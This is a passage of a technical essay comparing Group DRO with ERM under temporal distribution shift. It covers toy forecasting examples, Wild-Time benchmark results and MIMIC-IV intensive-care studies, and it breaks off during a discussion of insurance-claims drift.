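Someone who knew $p$ would forecast $4p$. ERM's forecast of 1 is right for $p = 1/4$, the frequency of abnormal periods in the past, and Group DRO's forecast of 2 is right for $p = 1/2$. The break-even probability is halfway between these two probabilities. Group DRO would still forecast 2 if the history contained 99 normal periods and one abnormal one, so the break-even probability falls very little as abnormal periods become rarer. It is 0.30 for one abnormal period in ten and 0.255 for one in a hundred, and never drops below 1/4. The size of the abnormality doesn't affect the break-even probability, because it multiplies the premium and the saving by the same factor.

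So if a minority of past periods were abnormal and such periods recur at the same rate, ERM has the lower expected loss. There is still reason to choose Group DRO if large errors would do more harm than the squared loss implies, for instance because a hospital would run out of beds, or if one suspects that the abnormal state has become more common.

The second reason is strongest when the abnormal period is also the most recent, since it could be a passing shock or the start of a lasting change. Fitting the last period alone gives a forecast of 4, with an expected excess loss of $16(1-p)$. This beats Group DRO only if $p$ is above 3/4. When $p$ is between 3/8 and 3/4, so that it is unclear whether the change will last, Group DRO has the lowest expected excess loss of the three.

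Minimising the average of the $k$ highest losses, the remedy for outlier groups described above, has no effect here with $k = 2$, because Group DRO already gives the abnormal period exactly half the weight. With $k = 3$ the forecast falls to 4/3, and the excess loss is 1.78 in a normal period and 7.11 in an abnormal one. This forecast does better than Group DRO's in normal periods but gives less protection in abnormal ones.

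The last two rows of the table concern futures outside the past range, which Group DRO's guarantee does not cover. If the next mean is 6, Group DRO loses less than ERM, but only because the new mean lies on the same side as the abnormal period. If the next mean is −2, Group DRO loses more than ERM.

The premium also appears in trained classifiers. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples, 10% of them mislabelled, then rotated the true boundary between the classes. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and the most robust version had the highest. Under large rotations, the order reversed.

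Robust training can sacrifice little accuracy. In another of their experiments, the training images were handwritten digits, with up to 10% of them replaced by typed ones. Robust training lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and raised it on typed ones by 1 to 2 points. By the formula above, with shares of the data in place of probabilities, robust training would give a net gain once typed digits passed a threshold between 5% and 17% of future images.

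The loss in average performance can also be large. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes tests on US census data in which models predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution found by a DRO method. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot. Namkoong attributes this to the worst-case distribution not resembling any real state. Both experiments used shifts between kinds of data or places, so they illustrate the loss but don't measure its size for drift over time.

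### One noisy period

In the examples so far, a period had a high loss only because its mean was far from the forecast. A period can also have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict. Take two periods with means 0 and 4 and variances 16 and 0. ERM forecasts 2, so its excess loss is 4 in each period. Adding each period's variance gives total losses of 20 in the first and 4 in the second.

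Group DRO can lower the larger of these losses by moving the forecast towards 0. It stops at 0, where both losses are 16. The noisy period now has no excess loss, but the quiet period has an excess loss of 16, because a perfect forecast was possible there. The worst-case loss has fallen by 4 and the loss in the quiet period has risen by 12.

All the weight is now on the noisy period, and the mean of the second, quiet period could be anywhere between −4 and 4 without changing the forecast. Smaller differences in noise shift the forecast less. If the first variance is $v$, the forecast is $2 - v/8$ until $v$ reaches 16, and 0 from then on. For example, a variance of 8 moves it from 2 to 1.

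*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) gives the same warning for group DRO in general. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) constructed a case with two distributions, one free of noise, and two candidate models. DRO selects the model with an excess loss of 0.21 on one of the distributions, although the other model's excess loss is at most 0.03 on both. They propose minimising the largest excess loss instead. In the example with means 0 and 4, this brings the forecast back to 2.

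In historical data, the noisy period could be a year of careless record-keeping. The training loss alone does not show whether a year is hard because the model is wrong about it or because its outcomes are close to random, and giving the year more weight in training helps only in the first case.

Noise causes even more trouble when DRO can reweight individual records. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong illustrate this with a regression line through the origin. In their data, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy outcomes, and the other 15% lie to the left and follow a different slope without noise. ERM fits the right-hand group and does badly on the left. DRO over individual records doesn't correct this, because the records with the highest losses are mostly right-hand points with large random errors. The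 method concentrates on those points, so it overestimates the true worst-case loss and still fails to fit the left-hand group. Grouping by period averages out the random errors in single records, but not differences in noise between periods.

### No drift

Finally, suppose that nothing changes. Ten periods share the same true mean and a variance of 1, which the modeller knows, and each has ten normally distributed observations. The ten observed period means still differ by chance. ERM and Group DRO are both right on average, so their expected excess loss is the sampling variance of the forecast:

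- For the average of all 100 observations, it is $1/100 = 0.010$.
- For the midpoint between the lowest and highest period means, it is about 0.019.
- For the last period alone, it is $1/10 = 0.100$.

The midpoint does worse than the average because it uses only the two most extreme period means. Group DRO would need almost 19 observations per period, instead of ten, to match the average. The total losses are still close, at 1.019 for the midpoint and 1.010 for the average, because noise adds 1 to the loss of any forecast. Using only the last period, which did best under steady drift, gives ten times the excess loss of the average.

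Adding periods reduces the sampling variance of the average much more than that of the midpoint. With 100 periods of ten observations, the variance is 0.001 for the average and about 0.009 for the midpoint. The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest period means, which tend to become more extreme by chance as the history gets longer.

These figures also overstate how well Group DRO performs, because in practice the modeller does not know the variances. The training loss of a period includes its observed variance, which with ten observations typically differs from the true value by 0.4 or 0.5. The squared distance between two period means averages only 0.2. Chance differences in variance can therefore outweigh the differences between the means, and the forecast then moves towards the period with the most scattered data. The noisy-period problem can thus recur even when all periods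 have the same true variance.

Duchi and Namkoong proved that robustness can also slow down learning itself. Their result concerns balls of distributions that reweight individual records. A parameter $k > 1$ sets how steeply the distance grows for extreme reweightings, and a smaller $k$ allows more extreme ones. With $n$ records, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks, apart from logarithms, like

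$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For $k$ of 2 or more, the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For $k = 1.5$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. For $k = 1.25$, it takes 32 times as much. They also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate in $n$ for all data distributions.

The slowdown arises because a method that gives more weight to rare, serious errors needs more data to estimate how common they are. Suppose a model makes a serious error on one record in 1,000 and none on the rest. In a ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case distribution raises the share of such records to about 0.9% for $k = 4$, 3.3% for $k = 2$ and 6% for $k = 1.5$. Yet a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such record, and the estimated worst-case loss is then zero.

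This slower rate applies to the hardest distributions for each sample size. For one fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate if the loss is smooth enough and the solution is unique. Group DRO over a fixed list of periods avoids the slowdown because it can raise the weight of a whole period but not of a few rare records within it. It still increases statistical error by a constant factor, like the factor of 1.9 between the midpoint and the average.

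## The Wild-Time benchmark: Group DRO on photographs, satellite images, health records and text

In the one-parameter model, Group DRO gave no extra protection against steady drift, because the next period lay outside every mixture of past ones. Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether Group DRO does better on real data that change gradually. It consists of five datasets, one of which supplies two tasks, with fixed rules for training and testing. Yao and colleagues used it to compare 13 methods, including ERM and a version of Group DRO over periods.

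| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Male or female student, from a portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 |
| FMoW-Time | One of 62 land uses, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
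| MIMIC-Mortality | Death in hospital, from the same codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| HuffPost | One of 11 news categories, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 |
| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 |

The two hospital tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database of admissions to a Boston hospital that other researchers have used to study intensive-care predictions. To protect patients' privacy, it gives dates only in three-year blocks, so there are two training periods and two test periods. In the other datasets, a period is one year. (Yao and colleagues describe the split of the satellite images in several conflicting ways, but their record counts match the years in the table.)

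In the main test, Yao and colleagues trained each method on the years before the split date and tested it on all later years. The average score weights every test period equally, regardless of how many records it has, and the worst-period score is the lowest score in any period. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In a second test, they retrained the models at every period and scored them on the next few periods, and they report similar conclusions.

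Yao and colleagues wanted gradual drift, so they left out a dataset on drug binding, where performance fell suddenly, and one on rainfall, where it hardly fell at all. Wild-Time therefore does not test protection against a sudden shock. They also tried several split dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's scores on past and future periods. This makes the test harder for ERM, so any bias this introduces should favour the other methods.

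### Windows of time as groups

A single year may be too short to make a good group for group DRO, because neighbouring years can have nearly the same distribution. Yao and colleagues therefore grouped the data into sliding windows of $L$ periods, each starting one period after the last, so $T$ training periods give $T - L + 1$ groups. HuffPost has four training years and windows of two, so its groups are 2012–13, 2013–14 and 2014–15. They call this method GroupDRO-T. It otherwise follows Sagawa and colleagues, including their correction for small groups, a strong penalty on large parameters and early stopping.

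Using windows rather than single years as groups makes the ambiguity set smaller, because only some mixtures of years are also mixtures of windows. On HuffPost, even if the algorithm puts all its weight on the last window, about 45% of the examples still come from 2014, so a future that repeats 2015 exactly is outside the set. But each window has more records than a single year, so its loss is less noisy. This matters most for Yearbook, which has only about 360 training portraits per year.

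### Scores on future periods

The table gives the mean over three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. Scores are percentages of correct predictions, except for mortality, where they are AUC multiplied by 100. The last column gives the average score on past-period records that Yao and colleagues held out of training.

| Task | Method | Future average | Worst future period | Past periods |
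|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | ERM | 79.50 (6.23) | 63.09 (5.15) | 97.99 (1.40) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 77.06 (1.67) | 60.96 (1.83) | 96.04 (0.45) |
| FMoW-Time | ERM | 54.07 (0.25) | 46.00 (0.79) | 58.07 (0.15) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 43.87 (0.55) | 36.60 (1.25) | 46.57 (0.57) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | ERM | 61.33 (3.45) | 59.46 (3.66) | 73.00 (2.94) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 56.12 (4.35) | 53.12 (4.41) | 69.70 (4.71) |
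| MIMIC-Mortality | ERM | 72.89 (8.96) | 65.80 (12.3) | 90.89 (0.59) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 76.88 (4.74) | 71.40 (6.84) | 89.22 (0.46) |
| HuffPost | ERM | 70.42 (1.15) | 68.71 (1.36) | 79.40 (0.05) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 69.53 (0.54) | 67.68 (0.78) | 78.04 (0.26) |
| arXiv | ERM | 45.94 (0.97) | 44.09 (1.05) | 53.78 (0.16) |
| | GroupDRO-T | 39.06 (0.54) | 37.18 (0.52) | 49.78 (0.22) |

GroupDRO-T scored below ERM on five of the six tasks, in the worst future period as well as on average. On satellite images and hospital readmission, it had the lowest average of all the methods. (For its worst-period score on readmission, one table in the appendix gives 54.69. That figure and its standard deviation are identical to those of another method, so it is probably a copying error.)

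Group DRO optimises for the worst past period, but in these results that did not improve performance in the worst future period. Its worst future-period score was 9.4 points below ERM's on satellite images and 6.9 points below on paper titles.

Several of the differences could be due to chance. With three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference in average mortality scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.96^2 + 4.74^2}{3}} \approx 5.9,$$

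which is larger than the gain of 4.0 points. The gain of 5.6 points in the worst period has a standard error of about 8.1. The losses on Yearbook, HuffPost and readmission are also small relative to the noise, at 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors. The losses on satellite images and paper titles are more than ten standard errors. The benchmark therefore shows two clear losses for GroupDRO-T and leaves the other four comparisons open.

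Even if the mortality gain is real, it may not come from the worst-case objective, because two methods without that objective scored nearly as well. GroupDRO-T had the highest worst-period score on that task, but LISA, which trains on blends of examples with the same outcome, was only 0.3 points behind. An adapted version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the outcome in the same way in every group, was 0.8 points behind.

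### The cost on past periods

On held-out records from the training periods, ERM scored higher than GroupDRO-T on all six tasks, by between 1.4 and 11.5 points. These gaps show how much worst-case training lowers the score when there is no drift. For mortality, GroupDRO-T scored 1.67 points lower without drift and 3.99 points higher with it. Taken at face value, these figures give a break-even probability of $1.67/(1.67+3.99) \approx 0.30$, so a hospital should prefer GroupDRO-T if it thought drift like that after 2013 had more than a 30% chance of occurring. The other five tasks have no break-even probability, because ERM scored higher both with and without drift.

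The past scores also help to explain the two clear losses. On satellite images, GroupDRO-T was 11.5 points behind ERM on past years and 10.2 points behind on future ones, so it had learned the task less well before any drift occurred. Its accuracy fell less between past and future (2.7 points, against 4.0 for ERM), but only because it started much lower. On paper titles, the gap grew from 4.0 points on past years to 6.9 on future ones, so GroupDRO-T also lost more accuracy than ERM as the data drifted.

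On Yearbook, there is little sign that giving up accuracy on past periods makes a model more accurate on future ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared accuracy on past and future periods across many trained networks and found that the two mostly rose together, with a small trade-off only among the most accurate networks. The pattern was similar for average future accuracy and for accuracy in the worst five-year stretch.

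### How much of the loss comes from the set-up

The comparison between Group DRO and ERM may have been unequal, which would weaken the case against Group DRO. Yao and colleagues write that they trained the adapted methods "incrementally at each timestamp", which suggests one period after another, whereas they trained ERM directly on the pooled data. A network trained on the periods in order tends to forget the early ones, so Group DRO's scores would reflect the order of the data as well as the worst-case objective.

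Other evidence suggests that GroupDRO-T did not train incrementally in the main test. Yao and colleagues state in their appendix that all methods in this test drew examples from the whole training set, and they mention incremental training only for the second test. Their released code also has a separate "offline" setting for the main test.

The scores are mixed evidence on whether incremental training explains why GroupDRO-T did worse than ERM. On past satellite images, GroupDRO-T scored 46.6%, far below ERM and close to the 47.1% to 47.7% of the four methods designed to learn one period at a time, which is what incremental training would produce. On paper titles, however, continuing to train on each new year gave 50.3% on future years, better than ERM, presumably because the model trained on the latest papers last. GroupDRO-T scored 39.1%, so incremental training alone is unlikely to explain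 why it did worse than ERM there.

The length of training is another possible cause. All methods made the same number of updates on a given dataset. On satellite images, 3,000 updates of 64 images made 2.5 passes through the data. On paper titles, 6,000 updates of 64 titles covered only 38% of a single pass. The networks can hardly have memorised the data in so little training, so the weaker results must have a different cause from the failures of Group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues studied. But a method that learns more slowly would still have been improving when training stopped. The settings listed for Yearbook also include a learning rate of 0.1 for the window-based methods, a hundred times the general rate for that dataset.

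It is also unclear which years the groups contained. The listed settings give the expected number of groups only for HuffPost. Three-year windows over eleven years of satellite images should give nine groups, but the settings give three. Yearbook has 10 groups instead of 37, and arXiv has four instead of seven. For the hospital tasks, the settings list three or four windows of three periods each, although there are only two training periods.

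The choice of windows matters because it changes how much weight recent data receive. Collection of satellite images expanded over time, so 74% of the training images date from 2010 to 2012, just before the test years. ERM therefore gives recent data most of the weight, although it isn't designed to. If GroupDRO-T used all nine windows, drew from each equally often and picked images at random within a window, the share of images from 2010 to 2012 would fall to about 28%, even before the algorithm raised the weight of any hard window. The network would train on the few early images many times and on most of the recent ones less often, which could have made it less accurate on all years.

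### Other windows, less data and a control

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-overlapping windows. On satellite images, this raised Group DRO's average from 43.87% to 48.67%, closing almost half of the gap to ERM. Its worst-period score rose from 36.60% to 45.50%, nearly level with ERM's 46.00%. This is the closest result in the benchmark to what worst-case training should achieve, a lower average with less variation between periods. However, the result is odd and could be a misprint, because the worst-period score is only 3 points below the average, compared with 7 to 8 points for the other two window-based methods, also with non-overlapping windows.

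Non-overlapping windows lowered Group DRO's scores on the other five tasks. Its average for mortality fell to 72.78, slightly below ERM's 72.89, so the method's only gain depends on the choice of windows.

Yao and colleagues write that overlapping windows did better overall and that they therefore kept the results for *non-overlapping* windows in the main comparison. This is probably a slip, because the scores in the main comparison are those for overlapping windows, which are also the default in the released code.

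Compared with plain Group DRO, without sliding windows, GroupDRO-T improved the future average on every task, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The length of the windows had mixed effects:

| Task | Window length | Future average | Worst future period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 5 years | 77.06% | 60.96% |
| | 4 years | 72.84% | 56.05% |
| | 2 years | 73.42% | 56.99% |
| FMoW-Time | 3 years | 43.87% | 36.60% |
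| | 2 years | 45.17% | 36.97% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that shorter windows are marginally worse, but this holds only for Yearbook, where the drop is about four points. Yearbook has far fewer images per year, so its short windows give the noisiest group losses. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes a similar small-group effect in cell images. In one setting, DRO scored 52.5% with the images grouped by cell line and 42.3% with the finer grouping by plate, the tray that held the samples.

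GroupDRO-T also seems to need more data than ERM. Yao and colleagues cut the share of records used for training from 90% to 30%. On Yearbook, ERM's future average fell by 2.5 points, to 77.05%, while GroupDRO-T's fell by 16.6 points, to 60.45%. The 60.45% figure is doubtful because the same table gives identical future scores for the adapted version of IRM. But GroupDRO-T's accuracy on past portraits also fell, from 96.0% to 77.6%. On satellite images, GroupDRO-T remained about 11 points behind ERM.

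With less data, GroupDRO-T scored higher than ERM on both hospital tasks, by 2.2 points for mortality and 4.6 for readmission. The readmission result means little because its standard deviation was 15.3 points. On HuffPost, all methods dropped to between 11% and 16% on future headlines, not far above guessing among 11 categories, so those runs don't show which method is better. On paper titles, both scores were slightly higher than with three times the data, which is consistent with training having been too short to get through the full dataset.

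As a control, Yao and colleagues trained ERM on records from all years, including the test years, and scored it on the original test records. The improvement over ordinary ERM is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the drift costs, and so of how much any protection could recover:

| Task | ERM trained on the past | ERM trained on all years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 94.57 | +15.1 |
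| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 57.80 | +3.7 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.33 | 57.18 | −4.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.89 | 91.00 | +18.1 |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 78.11 | +7.7 |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 52.12 | +6.2 |

(For the first Yearbook figure, the original comparison has 81.98, which is the score of a different method. The table here uses ERM's own score.)

Drift lowered ERM's score by only about 4 points on satellite images, so even perfect protection could not have made up for the 10 points that GroupDRO-T lost. Drift had the largest effect on mortality prediction, the only task on which GroupDRO-T outperformed ERM. On readmission, adding data from the test years lowered the score, so drift may not be the main reason that predictions were worse after 2013. The estimated effects of drift may generally be too large, because the test set contains every record from the test years and it is unclear from the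 description whether some of them were also in the training data.

### Later runs on the same data

Later work supports the finding that Group DRO does poorly on the satellite images. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 46.8% for Group DRO and 52.6% for ERM, with worst-group scores of 31.2% and 34.9%. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that Group DRO and similar methods do no better than ERM on these images. Both papers used an earlier version of the dataset, FMoW-WILDS, in which both regions and years differ, so they don't test protection against temporal drift alone.

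A milder form of worst-case training did no harm on average, but it did not improve on ERM either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, used years as the groups in FMoW-WILDS and tested EQRM, which minimises a high quantile of the group losses instead of the maximum. EQRM scored 46.9% on average and ERM 46.7%, a difference well within the variation over five seeds. In the worst region, EQRM scored 1.8 points lower than ERM. The average result is consistent with the idea that the maximum is too demanding a target for these data.

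For the Wild-Time versions of Yearbook and the satellite images, *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports accuracies broadly consistent with the original ones. The gaps between methods are less stable. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used different splits and tested IRM but not Group DRO. On satellite images, IRM was 4.8 points behind ERM, whereas the adapted version of IRM in the original benchmark was 9.1 points behind, almost as far as GroupDRO-T. On Yearbook, IRM was 6.1 points ahead of ERM, compared with 1.0 in the original. If results for Group DRO vary as much, another set-up could considerably reduce its deficit to ERM on satellite images and turn its small deficit on Yearbook into a gain.

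Nobody seems to have settled that question for Yearbook. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, list a GroupDRO-T score for Yearbook, but they copied the score from Wild-Time. They did run Group DRO on another dataset that spans many decades, where the task is to predict whether a house sold for more than the average price. The training houses dated from 1900 to 1950, with one group per decade, and the test houses from the following 50 years. Group DRO was right for 74.8% of the newer houses and ERM for 73.9%. The difference is well within the noise, but Group DRO varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points against 5.0. It was also more accurate on the older houses (85.3% against 82.4%).

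Lin, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger benefit in artificial data with a misleading shortcut. One input agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time in every period, while the agreement of other inputs changed over time. When it changed at a steady rate, ERM was right on only 25% of the test data and Group DRO on 47%, which is still worse than random guessing. When it rose and fell in waves, the figures were 36% and 61%. These results somewhat overstate Group DRO's performance, because the researchers tried several numbers of groups and reported the best.

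In such data, the shortcut's relation to the label varies between past periods, so a model can lower its loss on the worst period by relying on the stable input instead. The waterbird photographs have a similar structure. Yao and colleagues note that methods of this kind tend to outperform ERM on such constructed datasets but not under natural drift.

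## Intensive-care predictions from 2008 to 2019

Wild-Time's hospital results were too noisy to show whether Group DRO helps with medical records. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested this more precisely in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using the same Boston database, MIMIC-IV. They trained 20 neural networks for each outcome and method, compared with Wild-Time's three runs, and trained on three past periods instead of two.

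The patients were adults in intensive care, with one randomly chosen stay for each. The four periods (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019) have between 9,000 and 10,300 patients each. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted whether a patient would:

- die in hospital within seven days
- stay in intensive care for more than three further days
- start invasive ventilation (a breathing machine connected by a tube) within 24 hours
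- develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within seven days.

The inputs included earlier diagnoses and procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results and bedside measurements. For ventilation and sepsis, the researchers left out patients who already had the outcome at the time of prediction.

### Marked drift for sepsis, mild drift for deaths

Guo and colleagues first measured how much the drift harmed networks trained in the ordinary way, by ERM. They compared networks trained on data from 2008–2010 with networks trained on a later period, testing both on patients from that later period. A drop in the 2008–2010 networks' scores between periods would have been harder to interpret, because the newer patients might have been harder to predict.

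By 2017–2019, the old sepsis model was 0.090 behind in AUC (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101), the largest gap for any outcome. In the same hospital and years, drift was also clear for long stays but much milder for deaths and ventilation.

The researchers illustrated the sepsis gap with 100 hypothetical patients arriving in intensive care, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model raises an alarm when it estimates a patient's risk at above 10%.

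| Training data | Test period | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Drift caused the old model to miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms. The model trained on 2008–2016 missed the fewest cases, even though the one trained on 2017–2019 had the higher AUC. This can happen because the two models balance misses and false alarms differently at the 10% threshold, while AUC does not depend on any one threshold.

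### Group DRO against ERM on the same years

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained Group DRO on data from 2008–2016, with the three periods as groups, and ERM on the same data pooled. They also tested IRM and three methods that train a network to represent patients from different periods in the same way. In some runs, those three methods could also use up to 1,500 patient records from 2017–2019, without the outcomes, which gave them information about the target period that Group DRO did not have.

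None of the methods was reliably better than ERM on 2017–2019. Some scored significantly higher and others significantly lower, with differences in AUC from −0.003 to 0.050. A positive difference most likely means that ERM scored higher, because a gain of 0.050 would have been a substantial success, yet Guo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed to produce more robust models. If so, Group DRO gained at most 0.003 on any of the four outcomes and lost at most 0.050.

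The differences are small partly because tuning chose settings under which the robust methods barely altered training. For Group DRO, that would mean a step size $\eta$ close to zero, which keeps the periods' weights almost equal. The researchers had set aside much of the 2014–2016 data for tuning and testing, so that period supplied only about 23% of the training records. Group DRO with a tiny step size would therefore differ from ERM mainly in raising the weight of 2014–2016 from 23% to a third.

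The tuning data came from 2014–2016, years also covered by the training set. A setting that protects against unseen drift but slightly lowers accuracy on familiar years would look worse on such data. However, performance did not improve when Guo and colleagues tried stronger settings, so cautious tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

Another possible cause is too little regularisation. The robust methods took their other network settings from ERM, but in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO needed much stronger regularisation than usual. The study therefore does not show whether Group DRO would have done better with settings tuned for it.

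Guo and colleagues also cite theory that gives reason to expect little benefit. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a repeated game in which an adversary presents a learner with new test distributions by reweighting known groups. The paper proves that ERM, or a version with added noise, has the best possible worst-case guarantee in this game. The result concerns a sequence of distributions, so it does not contradict Group DRO's smaller bound for a single next period, but it shows that Group DRO's advantage depends on how one defines the worst case.

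### What newer data added

Newer data made more difference than the choice of method. On 2017–2019 patients, ERM trained on 2008–2016 data beat ERM trained on 2008–2010 data by up to 0.049 in AUC. Training on 2017–2019 data raised AUC by up to a further 0.071, though it did not always help in predicting deaths and ventilation.

These two maximum gains must come from different outcomes, because they add up to 0.120 and the largest total gap between the oldest and newest training data was 0.090, for sepsis. The additional past data must have recovered between 0.019 and 0.049 of the sepsis gap, leaving a shortfall of 0.041 to 0.071. A network trained on about 5,000 patients from the right period therefore did clearly better than one trained on about 12,000 earlier patients.

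The last comparison, like the control in Wild-Time, shows only how much a robust method could have gained. For sepsis, that was at least 0.041 in AUC, and on the more likely reading of the results, no robust method gained more than 0.003.

### Why three past periods may not span the next

Konti and colleagues use Group DRO for medical data because the mix of groups may change as clinical practice evolves. But when the groups are years, the guarantee holds only if the next period resembles a mixture of past years in every respect that matters to the model. With three periods, that mixture has only two free weights.

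The outcome rates provide a simple check, because a mixture's rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates of its periods:

| Outcome | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Long stay | 29.8% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| Ventilation | 10.2% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Sepsis | 12.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

No mixture of the first three periods has more than 31.0% long stays. The rate in 2017–2019 is higher, so that period lies outside all such mixtures, at a total variation distance of at least 0.042. For the other three outcomes, the 2017–2019 rate is within the past range, but the period could still differ from every mixture of the earlier ones. Sepsis, one of these three, had the largest drift of all the outcomes, so the cause must be a change in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome.

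The share of patients recorded as white also followed a trend, falling from 75% in the first period to 66%, 63% and finally 61%, so the last period was again outside the range of the earlier periods.

Three training periods would be few even without a trend. If all four periods were random draws from the same source, and the model were fixed before any of them was seen, each period would be equally likely to have the highest loss. The fourth would then be worse than the first three one time in four. Training on the first three makes this more likely, because the model fits their peculiarities.

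In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) analyse how many distributions a learner needs to sample before worst-case training on them gives a model that does well on almost all others from the same source. The number depends on how easily models can succeed on some distributions while failing on others. They measure this by the size of the largest set of distributions for which every split into two parts has some model with low error on one part and high error on the other.

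That set has at most about $d \log(1/\alpha)$ members, where $d$ is the complexity of the model class and $\alpha$ is the gap between a "low" and a "high" error. A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs has $d = 1{,}001$, so this bound is of little use with only three periods. The set can be much smaller, with only one member if all the distributions are sufficiently alike. But the theory assumes random draws, which successive years in a hospital are not.

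### Changes in how hospitals record data

American hospitals switched abruptly from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 13,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. In MIMIC-IV, the old codes run to 2015 and the new ones start in 2016. The old codes therefore cover about two thirds of the 2014–2016 period, and no mixture of the three training periods can consist mostly of patients with new codes, as the 2017–2019 period does.

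Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied what this did to predictions of death in hospital. They used 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV and trained tree-based models on each year separately, then tested every model on every year. The years fell into two clusters, roughly before and after the new codes. Models did best on years from their own cluster, even though the death rate hardly changed.

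Mapping both editions to common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, did not remove the break. Some chapters became more or less common, and the link between certain chapters and death also changed. The researchers had to estimate each admission's year from its three-year block, so the exact timing is uncertain and the break may look sharper than it was. They reached the same main conclusions with the original blocks.

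The coding change may explain why mortality prediction deteriorated so much in Wild-Time, where the inputs were diagnosis and treatment codes, but only mildly in the study by Guo and colleagues. The networks in that study also used laboratory results and bedside measurements, and the only diagnoses they used were from before the admission. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) also found that predictions of death in intensive care were fairly stable in MIMIC-IV.

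Old data can protect a model when recording practices return to an earlier form. Zhou and colleagues describe a US cancer registry that introduced a set of codes for the extent of lung cancer in 1988 and dropped them after 2003. Models trained on a four-year window relied on these codes, and their accuracy fell sharply when the codes disappeared. Models trained on a sample of the same size from the whole history avoided the fall, presumably because they had learned to predict without the codes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of past distributions prepares a model for the return of similar conditions. They used average rather than worst-case training, so pooling the years was enough to avoid the fall in this case.

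### Drift across many medical outcomes

Four outcomes at one hospital are a small sample. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) examined 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020, using claims for more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They treated each combination of outcome and year as a separate task, which gave 1,010 tasks. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on the current year had a higher AUC on current patients than the previous year's model, by a statistically significant margin of more than 0.01.

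Only 98 tasks, or 9.7%, met this standard, and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In most years, then, protection against one year's drift could have recovered little performance. However, these gaps are after a single year, whereas Guo and colleagues measured drift over as much as nine years.

The cases that Ji and colleagues examined closely differ in whether any use of past data could have helped:

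- **Kidney function:** Laboratories switched to a new formula in 2018 and recorded the results under a different name. Combining the old and new measures into one outcome solved the problem, and the 2017 and 2018 models then both scored about 0.91 on 2018 patients.
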